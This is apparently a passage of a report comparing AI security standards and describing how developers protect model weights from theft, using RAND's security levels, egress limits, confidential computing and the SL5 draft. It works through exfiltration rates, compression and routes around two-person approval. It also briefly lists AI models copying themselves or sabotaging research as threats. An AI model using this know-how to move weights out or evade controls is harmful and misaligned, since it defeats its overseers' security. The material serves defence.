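Suppose an assessor visits a company that sells hiring software and asks which accounts can open the model file. She learns that the program that answers users shares an account with the training pipeline, so it can overwrite the weights although it only needs to read them. AC-6 alone would support a finding against the company, but the entry makes the fault easier to spot because it includes instructions to check model artifacts and software accounts as well as people.

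The entry calls only for organisations to "consider" separate identities, so a company that did so but kept one shared account with narrow rights might still pass. It also does not specify who may copy the weights, whether two people must approve a copy, or how often someone must review the accounts. The EU Code of Practice does require a review every six months.

Only the entry for RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, fills in part of a blank. The company has to scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the entry still leaves blank for the company to set. An assessor can check the first two conditions by comparing scan dates with the dates of deployments and new model versions, although the company could argue about whether a change was significant.

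The entry for SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration (the removal of data from the network), is less useful for large weights. The overlay would add this control, which is not in the moderate baseline, but the entry focuses mostly on what attackers can learn by using the application. It suggests testing whether an attacker can plant data in the model to draw out more of the training data. It sets no cap on outgoing data, and the frequency of tests "may depend on" how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

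SC-7(10) is also based on the assumption that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training than after deployment. That may be reasonable for a model that predicts machine failures, but it is backwards for a developer of large language models, whose finished weights are in the training environment, and worth stealing, before any customer can use the model.

NIST named 48 more controls and extensions that the predictive overlay might include but gave no AI-specific text for them. Several would directly address altered weights, such as access restrictions for changes (CM-5), integrity checks (SI-7), provenance (SR-4) and component authenticity (SR-11). Others have less to do with the model, such as automatic voltage controls and consent to the use of personal data. NIST said that the list is incomplete and that the samples illustrate the level of detail, so the first public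 draft may be more specific.

The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST has told organisations they can use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. Contracts could make the overlays binding on some companies, for example if the Department of Defense uses them in the AI security framework that Congress ordered.

### The European draft for high-risk systems

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have drafted a standard, prEN 18282, to help providers of high-risk systems comply with Article 15(5) of the AI Act. Companies may also use it for other AI systems. It does not support compliance with Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The introduction, table of contents and most of the definitions are free to read in CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The full draft is on sale from €149.80, according to the German standards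 institute's listing (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

According to the draft's contents list, a provider first records the system's circumstances and assets, identifies AI-specific weaknesses, identifies threats and decides which risks are relevant. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the result. For each attack listed in Article 15(5), such as model poisoning, the draft divides the measures into five parts: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

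A provider of hiring software might apply the scheme to a tampered adapter as follows:

- Prevent: accept adapters only from an approved training pipeline.
- Detect: raise an alert when the rankings of a fixed set of test applicants change.
- Respond: take the adapter out of service.
- Resolve: retrain it on clean data and close the gap that let the intruder in.
- Control: have a person review every rejection until the new adapter has proved itself.

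The European draft uses "control" more narrowly than is usual in security, to mean a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. In NIST's catalogue, all five measures would count as controls. A company that uses both documents has to keep the two meanings apart, or it may report that it has "controls" for model poisoning when it has only measures to manage the damage.

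Most of the weight protections in the EU Code of Practice are meant to prevent or detect theft. The standard's headings also require a company to consider how it would respond, which matters for alterations because a company can recover from a swapped file if it notices in time.

The definitions cover weights fairly well. Model theft includes copying a model directly and reconstructing it from its answers to many questions. The drafters took this definition from the draft international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and added the model's parameters to what a thief might copy. A stolen adapter would probably count because it consists of parameters. Model poisoning includes deliberate manipulation of parameters, training processes or pre-trained components, so that definition would also cover a file that an intruder had swapped.

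System prompts appear in three definitions. They are part of a system's configuration, they can be part of the data a model receives in operation, and extracting one is an example of a confidentiality attack. A user who tricks a recruitment assistant into revealing its prompt has carried out such an attack. An intruder who deletes a line from the prompt is usually more dangerous, but the deletion is harder to classify. It changes the configuration but not the model, and the examples of model poisoning do not include prompts. Those examples are not exhaustive, so a provider could still treat the deletion as poisoning.

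Fine-tuning data counts as a type of training data, so the draft's measures against data poisoning should extend to the examples customers upload. An unauthorised fine-tuning run with harmless-looking data would fit better under model poisoning, because it manipulates the training process.

According to the table of contents that CEN and CENELEC published with the draft, Annex D lists "AI-specific assets" and is normative, so a company must follow it to claim compliance with the standard. This could help an assessor. If the final annex named adapters and system prompts, a provider could not leave them out of its inventory merely because they are small files. The annexes with examples of measures and recommended organisational controls are informative, so providers may ignore them.

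### Alternatives and exclusions in the European draft

CEN and CENELEC deliberately left conventional cybersecurity out of prEN 18282, so a provider has to find requirements for securing ordinary servers, networks and software in other standards. The omitted measures include disk encryption, staff logins, access rights on storage servers and limits on outgoing data, which together provide much of the protection against weight theft. A provider that followed only prEN 18282 could have a good plan against poisoned training data and still leave its weight file open to copying by much of its staff.

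The draft also lets a provider use another measure if a listed technique is not "reasonably attainable" for a particular system, as long as the provider justifies the choice in the technical documentation. The draft explains that methods for securing AI are still developing and are not equally mature for every type of system. That is fair, since no one can yet inspect a large set of weights and rule out a backdoor. But an assessor would then have to judge the provider's claim that the listed technique was out of reach, as well as whether the substitute works.

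The draft is supposed to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. If the final criteria are precise, an assessor could use them to fail a provider for inadequate defence against model poisoning, which is hard to do with the wording of Article 15(5) alone.

National standards bodies reviewed the draft in the summer of 2026, in a stage called the enquiry. In Germany, comments closed on 15 July, according to DIN. The draft's catalogue entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure for AI standards, they can skip the formal vote and publish after a positive enquiry, leaving the comments for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, faults that reviewers found in 2026 could remain in the first edition.

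The standard had not appeared by October 2026. The European Parliament updated its research note, *AI Act* timeline, on 21 October. The Cypriot newspaper Politis reported that, according to the note, only a standard on quality management had been published and the others were still in development. The Commission had originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and then by August of that year.

Companies that follow prEN 18282 can benefit from a presumption of conformity only once the standard is published and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission has cited the quality-management standard, EN 18286, the first for the AI Act. The presumption from EN 18286 covers Article 17, on quality management, and does not help a provider show that its model is secure.

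The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards organisations develop these texts. Greater openness would especially help smaller companies, which will have to follow the standards but may not be able to send anyone to the committees.

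### Finished lists that cover AI directly

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, has a general security standard for AI, EN 304 223. It is based on a voluntary British government code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and keeps the code's 13 principles. The standard covers an AI system from design to disposal and assigns duties to developers, system operators and the people responsible for data. A bank that buys a hosted model can therefore see which duties belong to its supplier.

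The ETSI standard is unusual in covering all three assets. It requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they pass on, so an assessor can check a host's weight file by computing its hash and comparing it with the developer's. The standard also provides for a log of changes to system prompts, and for separate development and model-tuning environments in which people and programs have only the access they need. It is less exact about theft, with no equivalent of the EU Code's 256-bit encryption and no numerical limit on how much data may leave the network.

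EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. It may still help the provider explain its security measures to a customer or regulator.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a larger list, the AI Controls Matrix, now in version 1.1. The first edition, from July 2025, contained 243 control objectives in 18 subject areas, including one on model security. The matrix also shows which party should be responsible for each control, such as the cloud provider, the model provider or the application builder. A customer of a host such as Fireworks AI could use it to ask who encrypts the customer's adapters and who reviews the accounts that can open them.

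The matrix's size is also a drawback, because a small software company that only writes a system prompt would have to discard many of the objectives to find the few it controls. The objectives also describe what to achieve, usually without specifying numbers, so the company still has to decide how many people may have access and how soon to remove a former employee's account.

The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, consists of statements that a tester can verify, sorted into three levels of strictness. It covers subjects including access control, the supply chain and the management of models over their lifetime. This form suits software teams because they can turn many of the statements into automatic tests that run before each release. It is less suited to controls outside the software, such as background checks or rules on who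 may enter the server room.

### Lists that extend existing catalogues

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has already attempted something similar to NIST's overlays. Its 2025 SAFE-AI framework divides an AI system into environment, platform, model and data, and links the attacks in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, to controls in SP 800-53. An organisation that uses SP 800-53 can therefore identify the controls that AI affects without waiting for IR 8605. But those controls are still general, so the organisation has to write its own rule on who may copy the weights.

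RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* comes closer to that kind of wording in its control on access to weights. The guide has no official standing, so a company would adopt it because the controls fit its model, but would need another document to satisfy a regulator.

The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, has extended its widely used list, the CIS Controls. *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*, a press release carried by Zawya, describes separate guides for large language models, AI agents and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The guide for language models covers prompts, context handling and the exposure of sensitive information. The press release does not mention weights or fine-tuning. It comes from the Center and two security companies that helped write the guides, so it is a poor basis for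 judging their quality. If the bank already uses the CIS Controls, the guides are an obvious place to look, since it would not have to adopt a new framework.

### Guidance without fixed requirements

Some documents help a company notice risks but give an assessor little to test. ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard for addressing security threats to AI, is one of these because it only offers guidance. It was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC borrowed its definitions in May 2026.

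NIST's Cyber AI Profile has a similar purpose. NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and protecting against attackers who use AI. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing security, to these three subjects. The framework has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

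The law firm Goodwin's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) describes the profile as a set of priorities and recommended considerations with no specific requirements. For example, the profile recommends that the relevant teams understand which business results depend on AI and be able to respond when an AI system makes an error. A board could use this to ask who is responsible for the mortgage assistant, but an assessor could not use it to decide whether a change to the assistant's prompt needed a second approval. Goodwin adds that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that follow such frameworks as more secure.

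Another NIST draft, SP 800-239, covers data centres used to train and run models. Mondaq's legal commentary *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that NIST compares an AI data centre with a high-performance computing system, which scientists use for large simulations, and looks for gaps in security. The comparison is sensible because both use many specialised machines in parallel and move very large files. Rules that work for office computers, such as inspecting every outgoing file, may be impractical when a training run constantly writes terabytes to storage.

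The draft gives recommendations on access, management, computation and data storage. It says data-centre operators, tenants and model owners share responsibility for security, but according to the commentary it emphasises operators more. That makes it more useful to an independent host than to the bank. An operator can separate one tenant's storage from another's, but it cannot tell whether the bank's employee was supposed to remove the line about fees from a prompt.

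NIST accepted comments on the draft of SP 800-239 until 25 September 2026, and described it as groundwork for later guidelines. It is voluntary for private companies, but according to the commentary it will probably influence government purchasing, as earlier NIST publications did. SP 800-53, for example, reached many contractors through procurement rules and FedRAMP. A data-centre operator with federal customers therefore has a reason to compare its defences with the draft now, even though no one can yet certify them against it.

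### How to choose a starting list

The table compares the lists by what a company can do with them. A list is "testable" if at least some of its provisions are specific enough for an assessor to find that a company has failed to meet them.

| List | Status | Best suited to | Level of detail | Weights, prompts and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 with its baselines | In force; required in some U.S. government work | Any organisation | Testable, with blanks to fill in | General controls; the organisation must apply them to all three |
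| IR 8605 overlays | Outline from January 2026 | Users of SP 800-53 | Mostly discussion so far | Model artifacts and retraining; generative AI and developer volumes to follow |
| prEN 18282 | Draft from May 2026 | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | Promises objective criteria; allows alternatives | Definitions include weights, prompts and fine-tuning data; conventional security excluded |
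| ETSI EN 304 223 | Finished, voluntary | Developers and users of AI in general | Partly testable | Fingerprints of model components, log of prompt changes, separate tuning environment |
| AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.1, voluntary | Hosts and their customers | Control objectives, with an owner for each | A subject area on model security; the company sets the amounts |
| RAND's lifecycle guide | Published, no official standing | Developers and hosts | Control tables | Role-based access to weights |
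| SAFE-AI | Published, no official standing | Users of SP 800-53 | Links attacks to existing controls | Treats the model and its data as separate parts of the system |
| OWASP's verification standard | Community standard | Software teams | Testable statements in three levels | Model files, access and supply chain |
| CIS companion guides | Published, voluntary | Users of the CIS Controls | Recommendations | Prompts; no mention of weights or fine-tuning in the announcement |
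| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in May 2026 | Anyone assessing threats | Guidance | Definitions of poisoning and model theft |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025 | Managers | Priorities and considerations | Security of AI components in general |
| SP 800-239 | Draft; comments closed in September 2026 | Data-centre operators | Basic recommendations | Computing and storage around the weights |

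A company should start with any list that a law, contract or promise obliges it to use. A signatory of the EU Code of Practice starts with Appendix 4, and a cloud service that sells to the U.S. government starts with FedRAMP's version of SP 800-53. A company without such an obligation can use whichever general security catalogue its staff already know. Replacing a working catalogue with an AI list would be a mistake, because the AI lists either leave out ordinary security, on the assumption that it is already in place, or cover it only briefly.

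Which AI list a company should add depends on what it controls. The bank, which writes a prompt and may order an adapter, should start with EN 304 223 and have its software team test against OWASP's statements. An independent host needs the AI Controls Matrix more, because it has to agree with its customers on who does what. A developer with valuable unreleased weights should use Appendix 4 of the EU Code and RAND's control tables, even if it never signed the Code, because they are the most specific about who can access the weights. If it expects attacks by states, it will also need the higher of RAND's five security levels and the separate SL5 standard.

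Before adopting a combination, the company can check that it includes a control against an unauthorised person copying the weights, changing the system prompt or starting a fine-tuning run. If any of these has no control, the company has to write one itself. The drafts are useful for finding such gaps, but a company should not promise customers that it complies with them, since their requirements may change before publication.

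## Keeping weights from being stolen

A developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop before it chooses individual controls. Strong logins and up-to-date software will keep out most hobbyists, but not a foreign intelligence service that can bribe an engineer or tamper with a server before delivery. Defences against such a service cost far more and slow down research. The EU's Code of Practice leaves each company to choose which attackers to defend against, and most public discussion of that choice relies on RAND's five security levels.

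### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND (2024) listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software, bribing staff or tricking them into revealing passwords. Others are rarer, such as reading data from the electromagnetic signals a computer gives off, or seizing the building with soldiers. The researchers included a vector if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public.

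They then sorted attackers into five "operational capacities" by skill, money and staff. Each capacity includes everything the weaker ones can do, and each security level should stop attackers from one more capacity than the level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access only for relevant staff; a log of who opened the weights; basic encryption |
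| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; 256-bit encryption with managed keys; physical security keys for login; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies; interfaces that resist copying; approval by several people; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; output limits built into hardware; confidential computing where available; four independent layers |
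| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A developer that stops at SL2 is therefore trusting its staff not to steal the weights.

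The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each vector. The experts had to assume that the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences, and that the attacker was the most capable in its group. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers combined the answers into a conceptual "center of mass" and disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted. A score of 3 is therefore a rough consensus, not a measured success rate.

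These scores helped determine each measure's level. If a vector scored above 1 for criminal syndicates but not for weaker attackers, the defence against it went into SL3. Eight vectors scored 1 for all attackers below the level of a state and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals can ignore them.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and SL1 and SL2, but disagreed much more about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lower levels are therefore a fairly reliable checklist, while the upper two are closer to informed proposals. RAND warned that its estimates may be too low because many state operations never become public.

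### Fewer copies in fewer places

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the least protected one. A developer may have copies on the training machines, in the research department, in several data centres that serve customers, and in backups. At SL2, researchers may make their own copies if the developer regularly searches for such copies and each one meets the rules. SL3 allows copies only in a small number of centrally managed locations, on machines the developer doesn't share with other organisations.

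Central storage is inconvenient mainly for researchers, who have to use a shared system when they would rather work on their own copy. It also makes each remaining location more valuable to an attacker and more disruptive to lose.

This control usually fails because someone has forgotten a copy. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on SL5, said in the talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops. RAND's lifecycle guide, in its table of weight controls, recommends regular backups to help prevent theft. That benefit is doubtful, because a backup lets the company recover from damage but is also one more copy to steal. The guide's central inventory of models would help if it included backups and test copies.

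### Access, logs and second approvals

At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that limits the output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Some interviewees thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Permissions should also expire, so that an engineer who moves to another project loses access without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

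Limiting access to a few authorised people protects the weights only as well as those people's devices are protected. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began with a flaw in an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. An attacker who controls an authorised person's computer can act as that person, so SL2 requires a physical security key for each use of the weights or after a short pause, such as 60 seconds.

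Logs record who opened the weights and when. They deter employees who know about them and help investigators afterwards, but they help stop a theft in progress only if someone is watching them. An intruder may try to delete the evidence, so SL2 calls for logs that programs can add to but not edit, and SL4 protects them with hardware. Reviewing the logs takes skilled staff, and people learn to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

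Developers rarely need to copy a complete set of weights, for example to open a new data centre, so a slow procedure is justified. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, approve a fixed number of copies. This prevents one bribed or deceived employee from exporting the model alone. The delay matters little for a planned move, but it could prolong an outage if engineers need a replacement copy.

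Two-person approval fails when there is a way around it. A programming tool may have an emergency option that skips the second reviewer, or an administrator may be able to open the file directly. The second person may also approve every request without reading it. Besides reading the policy, an assessor should therefore try to export a dummy model with one account, using every route an administrator has.

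### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption at rest protects the weights on a stolen disk or a misplaced backup. It is cheap, and the main difficulty is guarding the keys. SL2 calls for a dedicated key management system, because a thief who finds the key stored next to the file can decrypt the weights almost immediately. Encryption in transit protects weights moving between data centres.

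Neither helps while the model is running, because the chips ordinarily need the weights unencrypted. An intruder who controls the server can wait until it decrypts them and then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

Suppose a developer wants to run its model in another company's data centre. It sends the weights encrypted. When the server starts, its chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The developer's own system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. The developer releases the decryption key only if this check, called attestation, succeeds. The chip then decrypts the weights in a part of memory that the server's operating system cannot read, so even a data centre administrator with control of the whole machine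 would see only encrypted data.

RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use with large models. Two years later it still had gaps. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights on the AI chip. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, so a technician with the right equipment and time alone with the server remains a danger.

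A subtler problem is that attackers could misuse approved software. Each small operation a chip performs may be harmless by itself, but an attacker who controls the order could combine several to send out weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or developers could merge many operations into larger blocks and check each block as a whole. The second option doesn't require the chip maker's help but makes the developer's software more complicated.

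Confidential computing also doesn't check approved software for flaws. If the serving program has a flaw that lets a user read the weights, the chip will still run the program.

### Interfaces that touch the weights

The programs that use the weights can do less damage if they can do fewer things. For customers, RAND suggests an interface that accepts text and returns only the model's output. Researchers need more freedom, and RAND offers three ways to give it to them:

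- They can use a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed.
- They can run any code they like on a protected server that limits how much data comes out.
- They can work without restrictions in a room whose computers have no connection to the outside, and which nobody may enter or leave with a storage device.

The reviewed functions are harder to design than they look. If a function returns a single weight, a program can call it once for every weight and rebuild the whole model. A function that lets an engineer freely choose how to score the model's errors can also leak the weights a little at a time.

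Much existing research software does not meet any of these conditions. RAND acknowledges that tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals often need full access to the weights. A company that introduces the new interfaces has to rewrite these tools or move their users into the isolated room. Under pressure, it may grant exceptions instead, and each exception bypasses the reviewed interface.

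### How long a theft takes under an egress limit

An egress limit works however the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network.

Two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, take about 4.4 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. The thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. RAND advises companies to assume that an attacker will keep only 4 bits of each weight, because models still work reasonably well at that precision. This cuts a file of 16-bit weights to a quarter of its size.

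| Permitted rate | 2 terabytes | After fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | about 6 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 58 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | about 570 years | about 140 years |

Even the figures for compressed weights may be too optimistic. Many large models use only some of their parts at a time, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. It recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file size. At 100 kilobytes per second, stealing a tenth would take 23 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats compression as a serious threat, and studies ways to make weights harder to compress and to mark them so that a stolen copy can be recognised.

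At most of these rates, the limit only helps if someone notices the theft before it is complete. According to RAND, most advanced persistent attackers stay undetected for years, so an intruder who needs 58 days would have plenty of time to finish. The company therefore has to watch for unusual traffic, such as very long connections or large outputs that no human could read, and be able to cut off the suspect account at once. The 400-kilobyte limit works even if no one notices the theft, because the model would be worthless by the time the transfer ended. RAND gives that limit as an example for a server on which researchers run their own code, and it would be far too low for a public service.

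*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining limits on outgoing data with identity checks, fast withdrawal of access and a "one-in-one-out" rule. Under this rule, the server may send a message only in reply to an incoming request. A hijacked server could then not send out weights on its own, so the thief would have to keep sending requests that the company can trace.

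The limit on outgoing data has to be high enough for customers to receive their answers. If a service sends 10,000 people 100 tokens per second each, at about 4 bytes per token, it sends 4 megabytes per second. A thief who could use that whole allowance would steal 2 terabytes of weights in about 6 days, or a compressed copy in a day and a half. A service that produces video would need a much higher limit.

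Compression can also help the defender, because ordinary text shrinks more than weights do. A company that compresses all answers before they leave can therefore set a lower limit without delaying customers. If text shrank tenfold, the limit in this example could fall to 400 kilobytes per second, and stealing the uncompressed weights would take 58 days. To reduce outgoing data further, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes having the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the protected area. The weaker model would then write the full text for the user.

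Some of RAND's interviewees considered output limits extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, the case for a limit seems strongest for a large text model with few users and weakest for a small model with millions of users.

A company that limits each account's output also needs to limit the total across all accounts, because an intruder who had taken over the login system might control them all. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need about 42 years to remove a 2-terabyte model compressed to 500 gigabytes, but all 50 accounts together could do it in 10 months. Separate hardware should enforce the total limit, because an intruder with administrator rights could change a software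 setting.

Egress limits don't prevent someone from copying a model through its answers. In distillation, a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The competitor doesn't obtain the weights and may get only some of the model's abilities. However, its traffic looks much like a good customer's. RAND recommends limiting the number of requests per account, looking for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and suspending those involved. A company that only limits each account separately will miss a competitor that opens thousands of accounts.

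### Vetting people with access

Insiders can defeat many of these measures because the company has given them access. SL3 includes background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights, and training staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a U.S. Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of its cases, colleagues had noticed something concerning before the arrest.

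Screening is better at finding past problems than at predicting new ones. An employee with a clean record may later fall into debt or receive threats against his family. Foreign agents can also hide whom they work for. RAND describes how a recruiter can pose as someone who shares the employee's ideals. An engineer who believes AI companies are too secretive might hand over files to a supposed campaigner for openness without suspecting that a state is involved.

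Screening delays hiring, intrudes on employees' privacy and loses the company good candidates. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign engineers whom it could not easily replace. Screening works best alongside the two-person rule and the limits on copying, which still offer some protection when the company has misjudged someone.

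### The draft standard for SL5

RAND's report outlines SL5, and the SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, is turning that outline into a standard. Version 0.1, the first draft, appeared in March 2026 as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, with 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families.

The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, knowledge years ahead of published research, several years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Only software that the company has tested and signed could run in an enclave, and nobody could write and try out code there. Each enclave would have to fit in one building. To move more data out than the egress limit allows, staff would have to carry encrypted disks.

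Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it cannot quickly add electromagnetic shielding to a finished data centre or new security functions to a finished chip. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Fourteen of the 43 controls therefore belong to the two families that cover purchasing and suppliers. Others require building features such as entrances with two interlocking doors and metal enclosures that block signals from the servers.

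For the same reason, the draft is not a complete list. It leaves out most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, though SL5 would require those too, and later versions are meant to map them. Its listed threats include AI models that try to copy themselves or sabotage research, but it has no measures designed specifically for them. Staff vetting is detailed in a separate document. The company would rescreen people with the highest access every 13 months, less often than in RAND's SL3, but would also interview their references and monitor their work closely.

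For SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, the SL5 draft requires hardware that limits the flow of data out of each enclave, so that the weights stay safe even if nobody detects an attempt to steal them. NIST's outline for its AI overlays sets no cap on outgoing data. The SL5 draft doesn't give a figure for its limit. The company has to work one out from the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the draft's appendix lists suitable thresholds as an open question.

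### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

Companies reveal little about how they protect their weights, partly because the details would help a thief. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the companies' general commitments and occasional statements, and on estimates by people who know the industry.

| Company | Its own statements and commitments | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
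| Anthropic | Uses egress limits; accepts that it must invest more against state attackers | At SL3 or slightly below, according to two unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Has several layers of protection, some of which use AI; its 2025 framework names no specific security measures | At SL3 or slightly below, according to the same sources |
| Google DeepMind | Its 2025 framework sets SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties | Included only in a general estimate for leading laboratories |

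The estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI come from a Financial Times report, which the Greek news site Newsit summarised in *OpenAI και Anthropic*. If the sources are right, both companies can repel common attacks but remain exposed to espionage by capable states. Anthropic replied that protecting the strongest models is a matter of national security and requires cooperation with the government. OpenAI replied that the security of its models is among its main priorities. In Newsit's account, neither company gave a security level of its own.

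Thiergart gave a similar estimate in May 2025. She thought most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few had begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment. The two estimates partly support each other, but neither is an audit, and the sources may have interpreted RAND's levels differently.

The information on DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks comes from Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo was the lead author of RAND's report and is arguing for more government action, so he has reason to emphasise the gaps. His criticism of DeepMind is still understandable, because by RAND's definition SL2 does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders, which seems too little for a model that could help to kill many people. He was describing version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework and version 2 of OpenAI's,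 so his account is weak evidence of what either company promises now.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic's own 2025 publication as the source for the company's egress limits. An outside assessor could not judge the limits from a statement that they exist, and would need to know the permitted rate, the size of the model and who can change the setting.

### Cost, research speed and whether SL5 is possible

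Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He doubts that companies will pay for them unprompted, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. He proposes that the American government develop the technology, test it in small facilities that run models but don't train them, and build the large centres later with industry. This would postpone most of the expense until a model is valuable enough to justify it. Companies at lower security levels would still pay for their own controls, so they would still face the competitive problem.

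Research would also slow down. Engineers couldn't try out code on the weights without waiting for testing and approval, and the rule that each enclave must fit into one building might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues would let AI models run many experiments outside the enclaves, under looser rules. They also expect that developers will eventually earn more from using their best models for internal research than from selling access, so cutting those models off from the internet would lose them less revenue. But a company that depends on customers today would lose much of its business by doing this, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a model could still answer users under SL5.

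A more basic objection is that SL5 may be unattainable. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could achieve it yet, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice falls short. The draft standard leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data.

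Supporters reply that partial protection is still worth having because it makes theft slower and more expensive and reduces the number of countries that can manage it. This is persuasive for most of the measures, which also work against weaker attackers. It is less persuasive for the most expensive ones, such as shielded buildings, which mainly matter against a few states and would achieve little if those states could recruit an employee instead.

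RAND advises companies to implement one security level properly before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on anything that takes years. A developer that has reached SL2 and is planning a data centre for 2029 would therefore spend most of its current security budget on reducing the number of copies of the weights, restricting access to them and rebuilding its research tools. It would also have to decide now whether to order shielding for the new building and which security functions to request from its chip supplier.

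## Checking where weights came from and that nobody changed them

Controls against theft do little for a company that downloads a published model, since anyone may copy the file. The company needs to know whether its copy is the one the publisher released, how the publisher made it, and whether it is safe. People often confuse these questions, and a "signed" badge on a model's download page makes that easier, because a signature by itself shows only whether the file is the publisher's.

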